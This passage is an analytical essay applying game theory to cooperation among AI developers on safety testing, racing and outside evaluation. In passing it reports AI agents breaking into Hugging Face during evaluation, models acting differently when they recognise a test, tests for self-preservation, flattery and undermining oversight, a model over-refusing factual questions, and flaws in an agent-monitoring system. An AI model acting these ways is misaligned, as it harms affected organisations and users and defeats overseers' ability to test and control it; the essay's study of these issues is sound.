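These calculations assume that firms never make a mistake about who has tested. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied what happens when the evidence is poor. Their firms sell identical goods and hold down output to keep the price up. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price might come from cheating or from weak demand. If the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed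 time and then resume the agreement.

No firm in this equilibrium ever cheats, but price wars still happen. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so they all know that the low price was bad luck. They punish it anyway because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices pass, and because no firm gains by holding back output while the rest compete. Green and Porter think American rail freight in the 1880s may have worked like this. On figures close to the estimates for that industry, a price war broke out about once a year and lasted ten weeks.

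Something similar could happen with testing. Rivals may not see whether a developer has run its tests, but they do see accidents, and a careful firm can have one too. Suppose δ is 0.9 and all four firms stop testing for a fixed number of rounds after any serious accident. In each round the chance of an accident is 10 per cent if all four test and 70 per cent if one doesn't. A firm that skips its tests gains 6 but raises the chance of a stoppage by 60 percentage points. It would lose about 8.8 from a two-round stoppage, so skipping adds an expected loss of 5.3, which is less than the gain and too little to deter it. It would lose about 11.8 from a three-round stoppage, which raises the added expected loss to 7.1, enough to deter it.

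With three-round stoppages, the firms test for ten rounds on average between stoppages, so nobody tests in 23 per cent of rounds even though no firm has ever cheated. A grim trigger would be worse, since the first unlucky accident would end testing for good. The punishment leaves models untested and the public bears much of the risk, whereas customers get low prices for a while when a price cartel punishes its members.

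Better evidence would reduce the number of false alarms. A penalty aimed at one firm would also help. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European competition case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one company's ships. Green and Porter assume that firms cannot identify a suspect, but an accident with an AI model can usually be traced to one company. Their assumption that the industry is stable over time may be a more serious obstacle for AI developers. When models change every few months, firms may not know how many accidents to expect even with careful testing, and so may be unable to agree on what should count as suspicious.

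### Threats that the firms would rather forget

According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation works only if it costs the offender enough and the other firms still want to carry it out after the offence. The grim trigger seems to meet the second condition, since a firm that expects the rest to stop would lose 6 by testing alone. But suppose all four executives meet the week after a defection. Each firm earns 0 from then on if they stick to the plan, but 6 a round if they agree to forget the defection. Unless something prevents that meeting, a firm thinking of defecting can foresee that the others will agree to forget it.

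Barrett looked for a punishment that firms would still carry out after meeting to reconsider it, and settled on a strategy called Getting-Even. A firm that has skipped one round of testing must test alone for one round while the others rest, and then all the firms resume testing. In the example, the offender loses 6 in the punishment round and the other three get 4 each. If they forgave the offender, all four would test and earn 6 each. The three would therefore rather forgive, so this threat fails too.

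Three firms can sustain universal testing. Each gets only 2 when all three test, so the two that have to punish a defector prefer to rest and get 4. When a test is worth b to every firm, Barrett's condition for full cooperation is that the number of firms be no more than 1 + c/b. That limit is 3.5 here, so four firms cannot sustain full cooperation, however patient they are. Barrett also proved that no other strategy does better in this game, where a player can only cooperate or defect.

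This strengthens Olson's argument about small groups, but it also implies that cooperation is easiest to sustain when firms gain least from it. If the cost of testing rises from 10 to 13, the limit rises to 4.25, so four firms can now cooperate fully, but each gains only 3 from doing so instead of 6. Firms punish by withholding cooperation, so the larger the gains from cooperating, the more they give up by punishing and the sooner they want to forgive.

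How much this should worry AI developers depends on how quickly they could restore cooperation after a defection. If testing resumes only after two rounds of mutual suspicion, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 loses about 10.3 by defecting, more than the 6 it gains. Most companies would probably take at least that long to trust a rival that had deceived them. Barrett also cautions that the argument is less compelling for firms that cannot legally negotiate in the open, since they may be unable to meet at all. The result is most troubling for the firms most like a community, those that are on good terms and talk often.

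### Agreements among some of the firms

If four firms cannot sustain an agreement, three of them may still reach one without the fourth. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, examined this possibility for cartels in which some of an industry's firms set the price and the outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members because they get the high price without restricting their output, which would seem to make any cartel unstable.

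When a firm leaves a cartel, the price falls, which can make leaving unprofitable. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, given that fall in price, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. They proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a cartel that is stable in both ways. One can find it by starting with a single firm and adding others as long as the next would gain by joining. In their example, the only stable size is three, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

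Barrett applied the same idea to treaties. Each country decides whether to sign, then the signatories jointly choose what is best for them as a group, while every other country acts alone. Barrett assumes that signatories keep their word. Using the figures for testing, three firms that decide jointly will test, because each gets 12 in benefits at a cost of 10 and earns 2. The fourth free rides and earns 12. It stays out because it would earn only 6 by joining. None of the three leaves, because the remaining two would each get only 8 in benefits at a cost of 10 and would stop testing, so the firm that left would earn 0 instead of 2.

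The result is three firms' worth of testing instead of four, and a total gain of 18 instead of 24. That is much better than nothing if the benefits of testing add up, but it would be worthless under a weakest-link rule, since the fourth firm could cause the accident by itself.

The four firms might try to prevent this by agreeing that nobody tests unless everybody does. But if the fourth firm refused anyway, the other three would each give up 2 a round by carrying out that threat, so the fourth has good reason to expect that they won't. Mariotti and Ecchia (1997), in *The Stability of International Environmental Coalitions with Farsighted Countries*, found more room for agreement in a three-country model when countries look past the immediate effect of leaving. Foresight might not help here, because the fourth firm can foresee that the others do better by continuing to test without it.

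Each of the four firms would prefer to stay out while the other three sign. Barrett's model doesn't determine which firm stays out, but if they decide one after another, the first to choose stays out and the other three have to sign. A developer can therefore gain by announcing early and publicly that it will never join. If two developers do this and neither backs down, only two firms are left to sign, which is too few to sustain the agreement, so no firm tests.

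The three firms that do agree must also keep their promises to one another. Barrett thinks this follows easily, because the worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do if it left, so a threat that stops it from leaving will also stop it from cheating. Harstad disagrees, because everyone can see at once who has refused to join, but a member that cheats can count on the others to keep their promises until they notice. Harstad's objection is stronger where firms test in private. If the three will stop cooperating for good after a defection, each needs a discount factor of 0.75 when discovery is immediate and 0.93 when it takes four rounds.

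Some environmental treaties have attracted far more members than these models predict. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett attributes this partly to industrial countries having so much to gain that each would have banned the chemicals unilaterally, and partly to the threat of trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. A trade ban would hurt outsiders without requiring members to release more of the chemicals themselves. The firms in the example cannot impose a similar penalty, because they can withhold only their own testing.

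## Restraint sustained by fear of a common disaster

In a repeated game, a firm holds back because the others will stop cooperating if it doesn't. It might also hold back because it fears an accident. If one firm's accident would put the whole industry out of business, a firm that pushes ahead risks its own profits as well as everyone else's, so it may slow down even if nobody would punish it for speeding up.

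In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when fear of a common disaster is enough to sustain restraint. Their model has two AI developers that care only about profit and no government to restrain them.

### The model

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to raise its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, so with a hazard of 0.9 the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 59 per cent. The hazard can rise as the leading firm moves further past the threshold, but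 it does not depend on the other firm's capability.

A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's profits by about 22 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. If both firms advance by 0.1, each firm's profits rise by about 10.5 per cent.

The firms could both pace, which here means advancing along the threshold at speed g without ever running a risk. If they both raced instead, their capability would grow faster by 1 − g and their profits by (1 − g)(α − β), but they would face the hazard. If the hazard is constant, racing pays better than pacing when the extra profit growth exceeds the hazard.

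The hazard may change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to a firm as the real race.

### How much fear it takes

The firms' behavior depends on where the effective hazard falls relative to two cutoffs. The middle column of the table gives these cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

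| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth the firms get from racing together. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth while its rival keeps taking business from it. If the rival slows down too, the firm gets (1 − g)β of that growth back. Fiercer rivalry, meaning a higher β, therefore makes a joint slowdown worthwhile at a lower risk but doesn't make a lone slowdown more attractive.

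Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If both pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400 times a firm's current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but the hazard is added to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345 times the current rate of profit. Each firm would be 16 per cent better off if both paced, but racing is still an equilibrium.

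The lower cutoff also shows how much risk profit-seeking firms must see in racing before they hold back. If the hazard is constant, they will accept a hazard rate one percentage point higher for each extra percentage point of growth. If racing would add 20 percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth, they will race unless they think it carries at least an 18 per cent chance each year of ending the industry. Most other people would probably want them to stop at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the gains from capability never tail off, so a smaller risk might be enough to deter firms in a market that eventually fills up.

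### Why a lone slowdown can fail

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leading firm is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing immediately, so it races.

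If the rival would instead start pacing once it had caught up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 (a figure derived from the model but not reported in the paper). The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do later. Once the firms are level, a firm that slows down alone does not reduce the risk, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead.

Some executives have described their own position in much the same way. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did. That would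 put both firms above the lower cutoff if they meant it. But such remarks don't bind a firm to anything, and one that intended to race could make them too.

The pacing equilibrium has one advantage over the threats in Barrett's treaty models, where the injured parties would rather forgive a cheat than punish it. Under pacing, forgiveness is already part of the plan, because if one firm pulls slightly ahead of safety, its rival races to catch up and then both pause until safety catches up with them. If both firms have gone too far ahead of safety, they race forever, but by then both prefer racing to a long pause, so a meeting between their executives would not lead them to stop.

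Firms can soon get too far ahead of safety to be willing to pause. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 ahead of safety, according to a calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. Racing firms cover that distance in about an eighth of a unit of time. Beyond it, they would need a longer pause, giving up too much growth and remaining in danger throughout. The prospects for pacing therefore depend heavily on how far, if at all, today's models are already past what anyone can make safe.

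### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the setup so far, each firm can see how capable the other is. In practice, developers have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can't see the capability, and it produces no profits or risk, until the firm deploys it.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. By the time the other finds out, the defector has a lead of (1 − g)L. The other firm then races too, but it can't go faster than the defector, so it never catches up. As in the repeated game when customers don't switch back, retaliation cannot take away everything the defector gained.

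With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, secret racing is worth

1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

This is 0.345 when there is no lag and approaches 0.417 when the lag is very long. It reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.61 time units, so a firm would do better to defect if the lag were any longer. At that point the defector's lead is 0.30, which keeps its profits about 36 per cent higher than in a level race. The lags in the table are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, not figures they report.

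| Constant hazard | Value of racing if both race | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out, so secrecy no longer matters for pacing. The firms may still race, though, because Fudenberg and Koh also prove that joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag and the level of risk.

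The longest lag, 0.61, is measured in the model's unit of time, during which the profits of two racing firms grow 2.7-fold in this example. If that takes a year, the longest lag is about seven months, but a discount rate of 3 then means that the firms give next year's profits a weight of only 5 per cent. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the longest lag to about 1.4 units. The direction of the effect, but not its size, carries over to real firms, which tolerate more secrecy when they are more patient or the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation with staff inside a developer, could shorten the lag.

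### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

An older and better-known model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), seems to support the opposite advice about secrecy. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

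Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If µ is small, teams differ little in ability and cutting corners matters more.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
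| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only its own | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Everybody's | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In both cases the teams are safest when they know nothing. If they know everything and enmity is 1, the leader takes only as much precaution as it can while staying ahead of a rival that takes none. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore sets s at 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is more than 1 ahead takes full precautions. The information is dangerous because a team sometimes learns from it that its rival is close behind.

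In both models a disaster hurts everyone, so that cannot explain why their results about information differ. One difference is that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once. They learn how strong a rival is but cannot respond to what it does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, and a firm that knows its rival is watching has more reason to stay slow.

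The other difference is how much a small lead is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the slightest lead wins everything, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slightly more capable firm earns slightly more. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) varied this in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. In less decisive races, it matters more that firms often discover they are far apart and compete less.

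Whether openness is safe for AI developers thus depends partly on whether their race has a finish line, and it may also depend on what they disclose. Learning that a rival has exceeded an agreed pace helps firms respond, whereas a precise ranking of unreleased models could show two firms that they are nearly tied.

### Whether to stop first

Information can also do harm in a race that firms can leave, as Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin*, published two months before *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In the earlier paper's model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and can never restart. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

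If two firms can each immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level of capability at which it would not want to continue even if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same argument works for more than two firms, since each one that stops leaves fewer to persuade, until the last has no reason to continue.

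This argument is weaker when news is delayed, and it can fail entirely when firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing is so dangerous that stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing forever. Even a small chance that the rival is sane can therefore justify stopping. But if that chance is below about 5 per cent, no firm ever stops, however fast the news travels, and disaster is certain.

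If the chance is about 8 per cent, faster news that a rival has stopped first makes restraint harder to sustain, then easier. When a firm takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, two sane firms can both stop at once, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. When the news arrives somewhat faster, each firm would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Being the first to stop is worthwhile only when the average delay is below about 0.56 units, because a sane rival will then follow quickly.

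The problem of waiting for proof would also arise in other examples, though with different percentages. This suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could leave distrustful firms worse off, at least if stopping is permanent. Developers can usually restart a paused project, and Fudenberg and Koh expect that to change the results. The threat of resuming a race might lead firms to stop earlier, or it might prolong the race.

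### More than two firms

A third firm makes pacing more fragile. This is a weakest-link problem, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead. If three of four developers keep pace with safety and the fourth races, the risk is the same as if all four raced.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model any number of firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of them go into speed and existential risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative value for them.

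In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about the model, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the even bleaker result that, when the winner gains a large advantage, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a firm expects its rival to go ahead, it will suffer the disaster in either case, so a bigger disaster gives it no extra reason to wait.

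Fear of disaster deters a firm from racing only to the extent that its own restraint lowers the risk. Restraint can lower the risk directly, if the firm is in the lead, or indirectly, by getting rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about the indirect effect. In their model, if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its rivals slow down as well, and everyone may gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back alone fails because its rival races regardless. The models probably differ because a slower opponent puts less pressure on a firm in a contest to be first, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm earns more from extra capability however slow its rival is.

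### Firms that disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and where the safety threshold is, but AI developers know neither and may disagree about both.

Suppose that one firm thinks the hazard is 0.4 while the other thinks it is 0.9, and the other numbers are as before. The optimistic firm values joint racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried firm would much prefer that both paced, but since its rival will race anyway, it does best to race too. Neither firm is reckless given its own estimate of the hazard, yet the worried firm joins a race that it thinks has a 59 per cent chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time.

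The more optimistic firm therefore decides the outcome, and to the worried firm it is no different from the "crazy" type that never stops. A larger group of firms is more likely to include at least one optimist. If each firm independently has an 80 per cent chance of judging the danger serious enough to justify pacing, the chance that all of them do is 64 per cent with two firms and 41 per cent with four.

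The worried firm might sometimes be able to pay the optimistic firm to pace. The optimistic firm thinks it would lose about 0.017 times its current rate of profit by pacing, and the worried firm thinks it would gain 0.055. A payment of 0.03 would leave both better off by their own estimates. The worried firm would have to spread the payment over time and stop it if the optimist started to race, so it would still need to monitor the optimist. Competition authorities may also object to a firm paying a competitor to hold back its product.

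Evidence could bring the firms' estimates of the threshold closer together, which is one reason for them to share their test results. But firms could agree about the evidence and still disagree about where the threshold lies. A firm that thinks safety research is well ahead of its models sees no risk in going faster, even if it is very afraid of crossing the threshold. In laboratory experiments, players who did not know the threshold had particular trouble under a weakest-link rule. Commercial pressure may make the problem worse, since the firm that would gain most from racing also has the strongest incentive to believe that racing is safe.

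### A disaster that spares the firms

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and the firms care about no other harm. If they also cared about losses to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain. A disaster that killed many outsiders but let the industry continue would not deter them.

Many accidents would fall in between. Suppose disasters arrive at a rate of 0.9, but only half would shut the industry down and the rest would leave the firms unharmed. The hazard that matters to the firms is then 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so they race. A firm that expects a government rescue, or expects the public to blame only its rival, has even less to fear.

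*To regulate or not* (2019) presents another model of an AI race, in which the risk falls only on developers that ignore safety. A careful firm in this model has no reason to fear a rival's accident and might even gain from it. Fear of its own accident can still make each firm careful, but it gives the firms no common interest in restraining one another. Restraint through fear of a common disaster is most plausible for accidents bad enough to bring down the whole industry, but firms have the least evidence about those accidents.

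### Safety that does not advance by itself

Pacing is attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model partly because the safety threshold keeps moving at speed g whatever the firms do. With a constant hazard of 0.9, α = 2 and β = 1, pacing is an equilibrium only if g is at least 0.1, and racing at every point stops being an equilibrium only if g is above 0.55. Faster safety research therefore helps by making pacing possible and, if it is fast enough, by removing the racing equilibrium.

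The second effect is less reliable if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually with distance from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that if such a hazard rises slowly enough, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

If safety never catches up, the danger the firms have already created persists after both stop. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider this kind of risk in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm then compares the profit from going further with only the added risk, because it bears the existing risk either way. It stops when the proportional gain in profit from a little more capability is no greater than the resulting increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

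Suppose another unit of capability would raise profits by 20 per cent and the hazard by 0.05, and the discount rate is 0.1. The firm compares the profit gain with the ratio of the added hazard to the sum of the existing hazard and the discount rate. If the hazard is already 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, which is more than the gain of 0.20, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 0.4, the ratio is only 0.10, so the firm carries on. A firm in greater danger has less future profit to protect and is therefore more willing to add risk, which Fudenberg and Koh call having "nothing left to lose".

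Developers also do much of the safety research themselves, so the free riding that pacing was supposed to avoid can affect how fast the threshold moves. A slowdown could raise g by freeing staff and computing power for safety work, but it could also lower g if safety researchers need more capable models to study or if firms earn less and cut their research budgets.

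## Monitoring and penalties without a court

If a firm follows a safety norm only as long as its rivals do, it needs to know what they are doing. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and a regulator can send inspectors. Without either, firms must agree on what to show one another and find their own ways to penalise a firm that breaks the norm.

### What rivals need to see

How much the firms must reveal depends on the norm. If they have agreed to run certain tests before a release, each needs to see all of its rivals' results, including the failures. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A firm that runs the test five times has an 83 per cent chance of at least one pass, and it could then make the model look safe by publishing only a passing result.

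A norm about pace would require rivals to know much more: how capable a firm's unreleased models are, what its staff use them for, and how fast it is training new ones. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, while OpenAI was evaluating them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover every internal use of a model. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

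Each firm only needs to know whether the others have kept the norm, so an intermediary could look at all of this and report only whether each firm had complied.

Developers have tried three arrangements so far:

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who sees it | When rivals learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own reports | Whatever the firm chooses to publish | Everyone | Usually at release or after an incident |
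| Testing of one another's models | How released models behave in a rival's tests | The two firms, then everyone | After release |
| Embedded evaluators | Some unreleased models, training records and internal use | The evaluators and their host, then everyone after redaction | Months after the evaluators begin |

### Reports and tests by the firms themselves

A firm's own reports are cheap to produce and don't reveal secrets it wants to keep, but the firm can leave out bad results. Rivals can partly correct for this if they know the firm ran a test, because they will take silence as a sign of failure. A firm with a middling result then has a reason to publish it. This doesn't work if the firm can claim it never ran the test, so self-reporting would reveal more if the firms agreed in advance which tests to run and by what date.

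Even an honest firm may not know what it should report. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI spent months after the Hugging Face attack reviewing what its agents had done and notifying the organisations they had affected.

Rivals can also test one another. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, then published their findings in parallel that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic put OpenAI's models into simulated situations, with some usual external safeguards switched off, and looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help people do harm. It also tested whether the models could undermine safety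 tests and human oversight.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse, especially in being more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Anthropic had a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, so its praise for o3 is some evidence that rivals can test each other fairly.

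But the exercise covered only models already on sale, so it could not show whether either firm had tested them properly before release, or how far ahead its unreleased models were. Two firms that test each other regularly might also be lenient, since each will soon have its own models tested by the other.

Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, proposed a broader version in September 2026. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to let rivals evaluate their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This would reveal problems sooner, but it would also give competitors an early look at the product. Four firms would need twelve evaluations to test each other's latest models. Each evaluation costs the tester money but benefits all four, so firms would be tempted to do them badly.

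### The terms for embedded evaluators

An evaluator embedded in a firm can see more than a rival could, and it does not sell a competing model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to give outside teams "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter sets five conditions:

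1. Evaluators must be independent. A developer should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on what they find. They must also keep full editorial control.
2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
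4. The company must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or by cutting off money.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Some signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms. But rivals need these conditions too, because if a company can choose what its evaluator sees and publishes, the evaluator's report is not much better evidence than the company's own.

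### Who pays

The letter does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may still be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

Developers and evaluators have handled payment in different ways. Anthropic said it would pay directly for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, because the work was urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can keep operating if it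 loses a developer's goodwill. However, it has fewer than fifty full-time staff.

If developers paid evaluators from a shared fund, each evaluator would depend less on the developer it evaluates, but each developer would prefer that the others pay into the fund. Donor funding avoids that problem, but the evaluator then depends on the donors and still needs the developer's permission to enter its building.

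### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes OpenAI's statement that an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

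The three called the reasons a pretext. Balesni said OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Their letter urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon embedded evaluation. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators.

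The public evidence does not show which account is right. If OpenAI's is, the case shows why companies worry that secrets will leak through evaluators. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI punished people for being as open as evaluation requires. Either way, the dismissals may discourage others from talking. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and that they feared the company would search their personal phones.

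### What OpenAI has agreed to since

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow their intended aims. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over 5 billion dollars.

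Apollo's terms are the best documented. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will check whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can trigger this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo cannot report the lapse. It can say that OpenAI declined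 to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Rivals might then become suspicious, but they would not learn what happened.

This is still better than the terms of a smaller pilot that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched these in its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The pilot is evidence that outside researchers with fairly deep access can find problems quickly.

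Most of the criticism of the November agreements concerns access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

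Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator and notes that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes appear in the announcements.

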